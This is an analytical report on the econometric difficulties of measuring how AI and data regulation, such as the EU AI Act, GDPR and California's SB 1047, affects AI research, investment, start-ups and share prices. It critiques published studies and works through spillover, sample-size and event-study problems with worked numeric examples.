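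The 2% figure is nearly irrelevant to AI laws because of the index used to measure regulation. According to the OECD's *Product market regulation*, the index covers barriers to entry and competition, such as licensing, price controls and the running of state-owned companies. The OECD adds that the index reflects laws on paper, not how strictly governments enforce them. A country could adopt strict rules for AI models without much change in its score.

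The index is also hard to use for tracking change over time, because the OECD updates it only every five years and changed the method so much in 2018 that later scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. The study nevertheless covers both periods. Its data end in 2023, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. At best, the decomposition suggests that general business regulation explains little of the long-standing difference in research spending.

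The paper also uses research spending to check its patent results, arguing that the two independent measures agree. But applying difference-in-differences to the spending data gives the opposite sign. Between 2018–20 and 2021–23, research spending rose from 2.13% to 2.22% of GDP in the EU and from 3.21% to 3.55% in the United States. Subtracting the US increase from the EU increase gives 0.09 − 0.34 = −0.25 percentage points. The EU also fell further behind after GDPR and the Green Deal.

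The authors reply that the gap had been widening gradually since 2005 and did not accelerate when any of the rules arrived. Their figures make this doubtful. The gap was 0.82 points in 2005, averaged 0.80 points in 2015–17 and averaged 1.22 points in 2019–22, so all of the widening came after 2015–17. This does not show that GDPR was responsible, since large American technology companies were rapidly expanding their research at the time. But if a difference in trends justifies dismissing the negative result for spending, it equally justifies doubting the positive result for patents.

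### Healthcare AI after the AI Act's announcement

Comparing within a narrower industry should make the groups more alike. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) studied AI-enabled medical devices over six years, before and after the Act's announcement. It used data on regulatory approvals, patent filings and venture capital from sources including the US Food and Drug Administration, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the OECD.

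Their design is an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before an event and tests whether the outcome departs from it afterwards. In its standard form, the model is

Yₜ = a + bt + cAₜ + d(t − t*)Aₜ + εₜ

where t* is the date of the event and Aₜ is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The coefficient c measures a sudden jump, and d measures a change in slope. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, and used alone it has no comparison group to test that assumption.

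Graham and Nur Akcan found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals or patents. The exception was the OECD's data on venture capital, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. That comparison is only descriptive, and Europe's venture capital markets were smaller long before the Act. The gap would suggest an effect only if it had widened after the announcement.

A finding of no change is more informative when the study's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it would usually find, is small. Suppose regulators approved an average of 20 devices a quarter and the number varied only by chance. With three years of data on each side of the announcement, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5 devices a quarter, or 26%, but would usually miss a drop of 10%. Allowing for a trend would make the study less sensitive.

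The study also tests only the response to an announcement. *Navigating the EU AI Act* explains that makers of these devices must comply with both the Act and existing medical device rules. After the Digital Omnibus, the Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start only in August 2028. Manufacturers had little reason to abandon a device in 2021 because of a draft law that might change. American manufacturers are also a poor comparison group, because the Act covers any of their devices used in the EU. ScienceNews' *Europe strikes first* reports that the United States has approved more than 950 AI-enabled devices.

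### Deepfake forums and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Placebo tests work much better with dozens of similar units. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) studied the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House of Representatives passed the act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down.

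The researchers collected 48 weeks of data from three other websites. On each, they compared deepfake sections with a synthetic control built from sections for other sexual content. They started with 32, 65 and 13 donor sections on the three sites, then dropped those with too little activity or a poor match before the law. The table shows the average weekly difference from the synthetic control in the 23 weeks after the House vote.

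| Website and outcome | Weekly difference | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, new contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, new contributors of AI-generated posts | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
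| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Four of the increases are significant at the 5% level, which would have been impossible with the 12 units of the LSE study. On 4chan the section also ranked first, but with ten units its p-value could not be lower than 0.1. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count this result as significant because its p-value is the lowest possible. By that standard, a p-value of 0.33 would be significant in a study with three units, and the false positive rate would be one in three.

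Having many units reduces the role of chance, but it does not show what caused the increase. MrDeepfakes' users may have moved to the other sites when it closed, so the researchers treat the law and the closure as a single event. They conclude that activity mostly moved between sites instead of declining. The law itself might still have deterred some people, with the new arrivals hiding the effect. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so its traffic was still recovering when the House voted.

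On Website A, activity began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, before the vote. When the researchers reran the analysis from 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average weekly increase in posts changed little, from 737 to 763. They could not tell whether users were anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one.

### Why frontier AI offers so few comparisons

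Each forum had dozens of sections running on the same software, with a new count every week, and the law targeted only some of the sections. Frontier AI has perhaps ten developers, each releasing a few major models a year. Nearly all of these developers offer their models in the EU and so fall under the AI Act.

The tobacco study used 38 American states as comparison units, but most leading American AI developers are in California, and the other states have no frontier progress that a law could slow.

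Having several regulated developers helps because it lowers the smallest possible p-value. If four of eight developers were regulated, there would be 70 ways to choose the regulated group, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/70, or 0.014. It would be 1/20 with three of six and 1/10 with two of five. These figures assume that every group of the same size was equally likely to face the rule. If all the regulated developers are European, anything else that affects Europe will affect them together, and the test can't separate its effect from the rule's.

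Even with a valid test, only large slowdowns would be detectable. Suppose that chance makes a developer's yearly gain vary with a standard deviation of 4 ECI points. With N₁ regulated and N₀ unregulated developers, the minimum detectable effect is roughly

2.8 × 4 × √(1/N₁ + 1/N₀)

The factor 2.8 corresponds to a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With four developers in each group, the smallest effect the test can detect with that probability is 7.9 points a year, or almost six months of progress at the recent rate of 16.4 points a year. A rule that slowed developers by 10% would reduce their gains by 1.6 points a year. The formula understates the smallest detectable effect because it assumes that the researcher already knows how much gains vary by chance.

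Adding smaller developers would increase the sample but make the groups less alike. A company that catches up by copying published methods may speed up or slow down for different reasons than one that has to invent new ones. Counting each model as a separate unit does not help much either, because a company's models share researchers, data and computing power.

A synthetic control also can't match the leading developer's score, because it is a weighted average of the rivals' scores. If the leader's best model scores 154 on the ECI and its rivals' best models score 152, 147 and 140, the average can't exceed 152. The researcher can allow for a constant gap and match only the changes over time, as synthetic difference-in-differences does. But this again requires assuming that the gap would have stayed constant without the rule.

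Alvarez and colleagues also describe methods that can work with very few comparison units if there is a long history to draw on. These methods judge the regulated developer's results against its own past fluctuations, and they usually require those fluctuations to follow the same pattern before and after the rule. The pace of frontier progress nearly doubled in 2024, the year the AI Act entered into force, so earlier fluctuations are a poor guide to how much results could vary by chance afterwards.

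## Allowing for developers that move or comply worldwide

Comparing a regulated jurisdiction with an unregulated one works only if the rule has no effect on the unregulated one. This condition often fails for AI rules, because developers can move work abroad to avoid a rule, or follow it everywhere because they sell everywhere. These effects on the comparison group, called spillovers, can make a slowdown look larger or smaller than it is.

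Take two jurisdictions with 100 units of AI development each, and assume that nothing would have changed without the rule.

| | Regulated | Unregulated | Estimated effect | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 100 | | 200 |
| 10 units move | 90 | 110 | −20 | 200 |
| Every developer complies and loses 10% | 90 | 90 | 0 | 180 |

The regulated jurisdiction loses 10 units whether developers move or comply worldwide. If developers move those units abroad, difference-in-differences counts them twice, once as a loss at home and once as a gain abroad, and gives an estimate of −20, although the world total has not changed. If every developer complies worldwide, both jurisdictions lose 10 units and the estimate is zero, although the world has lost 20.

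A mixture of moving and complying worldwide is even harder to recognise. Suppose the regulated and unregulated places would each have produced 100 units without the regulation. An estimate of −10 then fits outputs of 95 and 105 (five units moved), 90 and 100 (a purely local loss), or 85 and 95 (a worldwide loss of 20).

*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) illustrates the problem with a study of New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase. Average employment per fast-food restaurant rose by 0.59 full-time workers in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in neighbouring Pennsylvania. The usual estimate is the difference between these changes, a gain of 2.75 workers per restaurant. But Pennsylvanians may have crossed the border for better-paid jobs, in which case New Jersey's law caused part of Pennsylvania's decline. If employment would otherwise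 have stayed flat in both states, the law added only 0.59 workers per restaurant in New Jersey.

Adding comparison countries does not solve the problem. Wei (2026) shows in *Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference* that if a rule changes every country's outcome by the same amount, no weighted average of the other countries can reveal the change. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) warns that synthetic control can make the error worse, because it may put most of the weight on the countries with the largest spillovers. If 10 units move from the regulated country to one of ten comparison countries, the simple average of the comparison countries rises by 1 and the estimate is −11. If that country has half the weight in a synthetic control, as the United States did in the LSE patent study, the estimate is −15.

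### How a rule affects developers elsewhere

The EU AI Act regulates many developers based outside the EU. Nagrath cites a count of 12 developers that have probably trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for the Act's stricter duties. Seven are American and one is European. A study that treats American developers as unregulated would put more than half of these developers in the wrong group.

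Fines depend on worldwide sales, which gives even companies that earn little in Europe a reason to comply. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion. The maximum fine for breaching the rules on general-purpose models is 3%, which would have been about $8.5 billion, compared with the about $13 billion a year that Microsoft's entire AI business was bringing in.

Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies would train a separate one for the EU. If a developer leaves out some training data because of European law, users everywhere get the model trained without it. A consent screen or a disabled feature is much easier to limit to one region. Developers are therefore more likely to comply worldwide with rules about training than with rules about the finished product.

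The Brussels effect is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules outside the EU. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) measured it after GDPR took effect. They followed more than 110,000 websites and counted the outside domains that each site contacted, such as those of advertising and analytics companies.

| Website's location | Audience | Does GDPR apply? | Immediate change in outside domains |
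|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% |

A researcher who used the last group as the unregulated comparison would estimate a drop of 5.4 percentage points for the first group and miss more than a quarter of the law's effect. This calculation assumes GDPR caused the whole 2.2% drop in the last group, which Peukert and colleagues could not establish without an unaffected group. The spillover may also have been brief, since websites in the last group were soon contacting more outside domains than before the law.

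Enforcement in one country can also affect others. France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) estimates that website traffic from EU users then fell by a further 5.1% relative to traffic from other users, with no extra change in France. Comparing France with the rest of the EU would therefore have missed any effect of the fine. However, the drop may have continued an earlier trend.

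Slowing one country's developers can also slow others that learn from them. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, to improve smaller models built by Meta and Alibaba. If a rule lowers the leading developers' scores by 5 points, and their imitators' scores by 3 because they have weaker models to learn from, comparing the two groups gives an estimate of −5 − (−3) = −2, even though the frontier is 5 points lower than it would have been without the rule.

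Displacement has the opposite effect on the estimate, and research spending can be very mobile. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, Wilson found that nearly all the research American states gained through tax credits came from other states. A 1% fall in a state's research costs raised research there by about 2.5% in the long run, while a 1% fall in other states' costs reduced it by about the same amount. But a tax credit depends on where the research takes place, while a law that applies to everyone who sells in a market gives developers less reason to move.

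Moving is easier for companies that already have sites elsewhere. *Real effects of climate policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) studied California's cap-and-trade programme, which put a price on emissions. Firms that were short of money shifted output and emissions to their underused plants in other states, while other firms did not. Large AI developers have offices in several countries and could move a project from one to another without closing any. Their researchers also don't need to be near the chips, since a team in Paris can train a model in a Texas data centre.

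### Recording the company and the place of work

Recording both the parent company and the place of work can distinguish displacement from a real loss. Suppose a French developer has 80 researchers in Paris and 20 in London before a rule is introduced.

| After the rule | Paris | London | Change by parent company | Change in France by place of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers move to London | 60 | 40 | 0 | −20 |
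| The company cuts jobs in Paris | 60 | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Only the legal headquarters moves to London | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The first two cases would look the same in data that recorded only where researchers work. In the third case, assigning all 100 researchers to the country of the headquarters would make it appear that France had lost every one of them. Analysts should therefore assign each company the nationality it had before the rule.

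The location of training runs needs its own column, because developers can move computation without moving staff. Developers rarely disclose this location. Patents can reveal some staff moves if a researcher tracks an inventor's address across patents, but they miss anyone who stops patenting. None of these records can detect worldwide compliance, because it doesn't involve a move.

### Finding developers the rule does not affect

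If a researcher can identify every comparison unit that a rule affects, the rest can serve as the comparison group. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) shows that this removes the bias if some unaffected units remain and they follow the same trend as the regulated units would have without the rule.

Butts gives the example of Empowerment Zones, a US programme of tax incentives for businesses in poor neighbourhoods. Researchers who compared the zones with distant areas that had applied and been turned down found significant reductions in poverty. Others compared the zones with areas within 1,000 feet of them and found no significant effect. Both results could be correct if the nearby areas benefited too.

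An AI developer's distance from Europe is a poor predictor of whether a European rule affects it. The AI Act doesn't cover a Chinese developer that serves only Chinese users, but that developer may learn from American models whose development the Act has slowed. It also faces Chinese regulation and American chip export controls, so even without the Act it probably would not have followed the same trend as European or American developers.

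### The 61-country study of GDPR

When regulation affects nearly every company, a researcher can use an exposure design, which compares companies that depend heavily on the regulated market with those that depend on it less. The 61-country study behind the often-cited 8% fall in profits and 2% fall in sales after GDPR is a good template, though its later history shows how fragile such results can be.

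Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, used data on 698,124 companies with patents between 2011 and 2020. For each industry in each country, they calculated the share of output sold to the EU in 2010, long before the law. In simplified form, their regression is

Yₜ = β × S × Aₜ + firm effects + country-industry-year effects + εₜ

Yₜ is the logarithm of a firm's profits or sales, S is its industry's share of output sold to the EU, and Aₜ is 1 from 2018 and 0 before. The firm effects remove permanent differences between firms, and the country-industry-year effects remove anything that affects a broad industry in one country in a given year. The regression then tests whether firms in more exposed narrow industries did worse after 2018.

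The design assumes that nothing else hit the more exposed industries harder at the same time. Brexit and the American tariffs of 2018 could both have done so. When the authors added controls for European industry trends, the fall in profits remained, but the fall in sales was no longer statistically significant. They also tested earlier dates and found a fall in profits from 2016, when the EU passed the law, but no effect from 2012 or 2014. They attribute the 2016 fall to early compliance work.

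The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The 8% loss applies at the average exposure, which was only 6.5% of output, although Vinals Musquera and Brennen describe it as the loss of heavily exposed firms. In the regression, the effect on log profits is proportional to exposure, so firms in an industry selling half its output to the EU would have lost almost half their profits. A privacy law is unlikely to have done that much damage, so the estimate may include the effects of other causes.

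Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, the version published in a journal, reports much weaker results.

| | 2022 working paper | 2024 article |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 698,124 | 276,638 |
| Countries | 61 | 31, all outside the EU |
| Exposure | Share of output sold to the EU | Share of consumer sales made to EU consumers |
| Profits, all firms | −8% | No significant effect |
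| Sales, all firms | −2% | No significant effect |
| Profits, technology exposure | No significant effect on large firms; almost twice the average loss for small ones | −2.1% |

The 2024 figures are for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The effect on profits linked to technology sales was no longer significant from 2019 onward. The authors do not necessarily interpret the link as causal. Anyone citing the 8% should also cite the later result.

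Neither version can measure a loss common to all firms. If GDPR had cut every company's profits by 5%, regardless of exposure, the yearly effects would have absorbed the loss and β would have been zero. If customers had left exposed firms for less exposed competitors, β would have included the competitors' gains and overstated the total loss.

### Applying an exposure design to AI

For the AI Act, a researcher would need each developer's share of revenue or users in the EU before the Act affected its plans. Nagrath reports that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%, but these shares of the European market don't show how much of each developer's business is in Europe. Mistral, for example, could have a small part of the European market and still earn most of its revenue there.

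Complying may also slow developers by an amount that doesn't rise with their exposure. Suppose one developer earns 30% of its revenue in the EU and another earns 10%. Both sell a single model worldwide, and complying reduces each one's progress by 3 points. Comparing them gives an estimated effect of zero because both lost the same amount. Adding a developer with no EU business would reveal the loss only if that developer was unaffected by the regulation and otherwise similar.

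With about ten frontier developers, the result would also depend heavily on nationality. Mistral would probably have the highest exposure, the American companies would be in the middle, and most Chinese developers would be near zero. Other differences between Europe, America and China, such as access to capital or chips, could then look like effects of the Act.

### World totals and bounds

Adding up all jurisdictions keeps displacement from affecting the estimate, because units that move between them cancel out. In the example at the start, the world total stays at 200 if 10 units move and falls to 180 if everyone complies. But no comparison group is left, so the researcher has to forecast what the total would have been without the rule. If it would have grown to 220, an unchanged total of 200 means a loss of 20.

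*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) shows that forecasts can identify a policy's total effect even when the policy affects every unit and the researcher does not know how the effect spread. The paper applies this method to police protection in Buenos Aires, which may have reduced car theft on guarded blocks but pushed thieves to nearby ones. The method requires an accurate forecast, so it is more credible over short periods.

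Another approach is to report a range. Let L be the regulated jurisdiction's loss, and let k be the change in an equally large comparison jurisdiction as a share of L. Displacement makes k positive, while worldwide compliance and imitation make it negative. With parallel trends, the estimate is −(1 + k)L. The table shows what an estimate of −6 could mean.

| k | Regulated jurisdiction | Comparison jurisdiction | World total |
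|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (everything moves) | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| 0.5 (half moves) | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| 0 (no spillover) | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| −0.5 | −12 | −6 | −18 |
| −0.8 | −30 | −24 | −54 |

If a researcher is confident that at most half of the lost activity moved and that there was no other spillover, they can conclude that the regulated jurisdiction lost between 4 and 6 units and the world lost between 2 and 6. Allowing for worldwide compliance makes the range much wider, because as k approaches −1, even a tiny estimate is compatible with a huge loss.

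Weaker assumptions can still bound the loss or establish the sign of the effect. If the spillover on the comparison group is zero or negative, the true loss is at least as large as the estimated one. Mealli and Viviens also show that if the rule affects the comparison group no more than the regulated group, a nonzero estimate has the correct sign. This assumption is plausible for a rule that binds only one group, but less so when both must comply.

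Wei extended bounds to many comparison units and applied the method to an Arizona law that made employers verify workers' immigration status. Earlier research found that the law reduced the targeted group's share of the state's population by 1.5 percentage points, but some of those people may have moved to the comparison states. Wei capped the total spillover at one, two or four times the size of the group in Arizona. Under all three caps, the data were compatible with the law decreasing the group's share, increasing it or having no effect.

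### Have AI developers actually moved?

Examples of AI developers threatening to leave a jurisdiction are easier to find than examples of developers leaving. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later opened an office in Dublin. If OpenAI had left, Europeans would have lost access to its products, but its research would have stayed in San Francisco.

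In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so moving would not exempt them. SB 53, a later California AI law, has since taken effect, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still based in the state.

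Moves in response to other kinds of rules are better documented. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models in South-East Asian data centres in 2025 to use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters and some engineers to Singapore that year. Press reports linked the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI, among other reasons. These cases suggest that developers can relocate quickly when moving gets them something they need.

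There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters, a research team or a training run to escape a law on AI models. But companies have little reason to announce such moves, and they can put their next office or data centre elsewhere instead of moving an existing one. To attribute that choice to a law, a researcher would need evidence that the company had planned to build in the regulated jurisdiction, and that cheaper electricity or easier hiring was not the reason it built elsewhere.

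For the AI Act, negative values of k are more plausible than positive ones. Most frontier training already took place outside the EU, and a developer that moved the rest would still be subject to the Act if it sold in the EU. Spillovers are therefore more likely to make a comparison between European and American developers understate the Act's effect than exaggerate it. Exaggeration would be more likely for a rule that applied only to training in local data centres, because developers could avoid it by renting computing power abroad.

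## Using investment and hiring data

Investment and hiring, which are inputs to AI development, usually respond to a rule months before capabilities do. Data on them also cover far more companies. Only about ten companies develop frontier models, but *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that 1,953 new AI companies received funding in the United States in 2025. With that many companies, a study can detect much smaller effects than it could with frontier developers only.

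### When less input means slower progress

A fall in investment slows capability progress only if the money would have paid for capability research and nothing replaces it. A company that loses an investor can borrow, cut its marketing or spend more of its revenue on research. Google and Meta pay for most of their AI research from the profits of their older businesses, so a fall in venture funding would hardly affect them directly. If investors fund a foreign rival instead, the investment is displaced and the world total stays the same.

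A cut in research spending may reduce progress by a smaller percentage, because a developer drops its least promising projects first. Suppose a rule costs a developer a tenth of its research budget, and its progress is proportional to the square root of that budget. Since √0.9 is about 0.95, the developer progresses about 5% more slowly. At the recent rate of 16.4 ECI points a year, it loses about 0.8 points a year, compared with 1.6 if progress were directly proportional to the budget. Researchers can't determine which relationship is right from investment data alone.

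A rule can also increase inputs without increasing research. A developer that hires 30 people to handle compliance has a larger headcount and budget, so a study should count researchers and engineers separately from other staff.

### Deal counts and amounts

Commercial databases such as Crunchbase and PitchBook list funding rounds, usually with the date, the amount and the investors. They draw on press releases, official filings and reports from investors. Small rounds often appear months late, which makes the latest year look weaker than it was. Many companies also began to call themselves AI companies after ChatGPT came out, so a researcher should classify each company by how it described itself when it was founded.

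Deal counts give a small first round the same weight as a round worth billions, while total amounts can depend on a handful of deals. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in March 2025, equal to 14% of Rogelberg's figure of $285.9 billion for all private AI investment in the United States that year.

In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion. The invented example below shows how a round of that size can affect a study of a smaller market.

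| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change | Change minus unregulated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated country, deals | 200 | 220 | +10% | |
| Unregulated country, amount | €2,000m | €2,200m | +10% | |
| Regulated country, deals | 100 | 80 | −20% | −30 points |
| Regulated country, amount | €1,000m | €2,490m | +149% | +139 points |
| The same without the €1.7 billion round | €1,000m | €790m | −21% | −31 points |
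| The same with every round capped at €100m | €1,000m | €890m | −11% | −21 points |

Including one round out of 80 changes the result from a large relative loss to a much larger gain. The deal count is the better measure of whether ordinary start-ups find it harder to raise money. For frontier capabilities, the big round matters more than the other 79 together, because the company that raised it may be the only one in the country that can afford to train a frontier model. But a single round is poor evidence of the rule's effect, since slower negotiations could have moved it into a different period. A study should report both measures.

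### Venture funding

The usual model for such studies is Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*. They compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world, and estimated GDPR's effects separately for the periods after its enactment in 2016 and after it took effect in 2018. Most of the decline in European deals came after 2018. A study of the AI Act could estimate separate effects for its proposal, its entry into force and the start of each set of obligations.

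Europe and the United States differ in many ways besides their laws, so *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) adds a third comparison, between industries that rely heavily on data and industries that don't. Suppose funding falls by 25% in Europe's data-heavy industries and by 10% in its other industries, while in the United States it rises by 5% in data-heavy industries and 3% in others. The estimate is (−25 + 10) − (5 − 3) = −17 percentage points. Anything that affects all European start-ups equally, such as a recession, cancels out. With this design, Jin and colleagues found a 19.2% relative fall in rounds that had American investors but no European ones.

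For the AI Act, start-ups with high-risk systems could take the place of the data-heavy industries. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets* sorted 628 German AI start-ups by the Act's risk categories, using a language model to classify each one's riskiest product. It found that about a quarter of the systems were likely to be high-risk, and that private funding did not yet differ between the categories. Comparing only funding levels could miss a change. If high-risk start-ups used to raise more than the others, equal funding today would mean that their funding had fallen relative to the others'.

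Whittaker's *EU AI Act* reports that Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) covered more than 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms, and that 9 of the 15 firms said they would focus on low-risk AI. Even if the 15 were a random sample of European investors, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 32% to 84%. The firms also had a reason to sound discouraged while lawmakers were still negotiating the text. The German data do not refute the firms' prediction, because the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

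Comparing AI start-ups with other start-ups in the same country would not work well. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) puts AI's share of global venture capital at nearly 50%. Some of that money would otherwise have gone to other start-ups, so AI start-ups would look well funded by comparison even if a rule had hurt them.

No published study seems to estimate the AI Act's effect on venture funding with a design like that of Jin and colleagues. Related research suggests that the effect could be positive or negative. Canayaz and Wang (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, found that technical AI standards were associated with more AI investment, while frameworks on privacy and social concerns were associated with less. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) estimated that the EU's rules for crypto-assets raised quarterly venture funding for the start-ups they covered by 7%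 to 9%. The increase was in late-stage rounds, with no significant change for young companies. Crypto start-ups may have had more to gain from regulation than AI developers do, because a licence could help repair crypto's reputation for fraud.

### The Milan study of new AI companies

A 2025 thesis from the Politecnico di Milano used Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023 to compare start-up formation in the EU and the United States before and after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It estimated a statistically significant fall in the EU relative to the United States, and the result held up in several robustness checks, including a comparison with the rest of the world. GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect. The thesis attributes the fall to uncertainty and the expected cost of compliance.

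That explanation is possible, but it would mean that venture investors reacted years before anyone had to comply, whereas they reacted to GDPR mainly once it took effect. Tomić and Dragičević used the same date and the same two economies and found that European AI patents grew faster than American ones. Start-up activity and patenting can move in opposite directions, since large companies file many of the patents, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on either result alone.

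ChatGPT is a more serious problem for the thesis, because it appeared in November 2022, in the middle of the period after the proposal. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that after generative AI spread, industries more exposed to it had 20% more start-up formation than less exposed ones. If American founders were quicker to use it, or more of them worked in exposed industries, the EU would have fallen behind even without the Act. Ending the data in October 2022 would test this. Any relative fall before then must have a cause other than ChatGPT, although rising interest rates might also have affected the two economies differently.

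Crunchbase may also have added the newest European companies more slowly than American ones, which would look like a fall in 2022 and 2023. Repeating the analysis with a later copy of the database would show whether the gap shrinks. If a French founder registers a company in Delaware to please American investors, it could also count as American even if the whole team works in Paris.

### Stock-price event studies

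Share prices react within minutes, because investors try to price in a law's future effects as soon as they hear of it. An event study measures how far a company's return differed from what the market's movement that day would predict:

ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ)

Rᵢₜ is the return on company i's shares on day t, Rₘₜ is the return on the whole market, and ARᵢₜ is the abnormal return. The researcher estimates αᵢ and βᵢ from earlier data. If αᵢ is 0 and βᵢ is 1.2, the share price should rise by 1.2% on a day when the market rises by 1%. If the share price rises by only 0.5% that day, the abnormal return is −0.7%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns for a few days around the event.

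The earlier data should end before news of the event could have leaked. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of firms that became eligible for certain stock indices, uses data from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a version that ends only two days before the event, which is riskier for a law the press has discussed for weeks.

There seems to be no published event study of SB 1047, and a good one would be hard to do. Fortune (2024) reports that Anthropic's involvement led to amendments clarifying that the state would not punish a company unless its model caused harm, which removed part of the expected cost before the final vote. The state assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, and Nvidia, whose results move most AI stocks, reported its earnings that evening. Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday a month later, after publicly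 expressing doubts about it. If the law would have cost a company 1% of its value and investors already thought a veto 60% likely, the share price would include a discount of only 0.4% before the veto and would rise by about that much after it.

Such an effect would be undetectable. If a company's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, the standard deviation of a three-day total is 2.6%, and a result must exceed about 5% to be significant. For Alphabet, then worth about $2 trillion, 5% is $100 billion, far more than any plausible cost of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares. Grouping several companies helps less than expected because AI stocks react to the same news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) treats model releases by five frontier developers as news events, so anyone studying a law should check that no major model came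 out in the same few days.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examined share prices around the April 2021 proposal of the AI Act. Companies that combined a larger EU presence with faster AI hiring had higher returns than others. The paper's explanation is that experience with European regulation is an asset, which it calls jurisdictional capital. The effect was stronger for companies in high-risk AI and for those that had dealt with similar rules before.

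Those companies also earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors were less established there, which suggests that investors expected the Act to help them take business from rivals. A rule that keeps competitors out can raise a company's profits while slowing the whole industry, so the comparison doesn't show that investors expected the Act to speed up AI. Like the 61-country study of GDPR, it can't detect a loss common to all companies.

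Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied an event whose effects are easier to isolate. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT without warning, and the ban lasted four weeks. Italian companies whose work depended more on generative AI lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones. The researchers also compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Small and young companies lost the most. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest the ban may have protected large listed companies from smaller challengers.

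The fall in share prices when Italy banned ChatGPT shows that investors thought access to AI was valuable to the companies that used it. It is not evidence about AI development, because ChatGPT's developer was in San Francisco and the ban did not make its models worse. Prices did not noticeably recover in the two months after the ban ended, perhaps because investors had begun to expect more restrictions.

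Faster AI progress can lower some companies' share prices. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined news about AI agents in early 2026 and found that share prices fell most at companies whose revenue the new capabilities threatened. If a law slowed AI progress, those companies' shares might rise.

Prices also depend on the return investors demand for taking risks. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) argues that uncertainty about AI regulation raises this return. A simple formula for a share's value is D/(r − g), where D is next year's dividend, r the required return and g the dividend's growth rate. With a dividend of €1, growth of 4% and a required return of 8%, the share is worth €25. If uncertainty raises the required return to 8.5%, the value falls 11% to €22.20, although nobody expects lower profits or slower research. A lower share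 price can eventually affect research by making it more expensive to raise money, but a company that funds research from its profits may not change its research at all.

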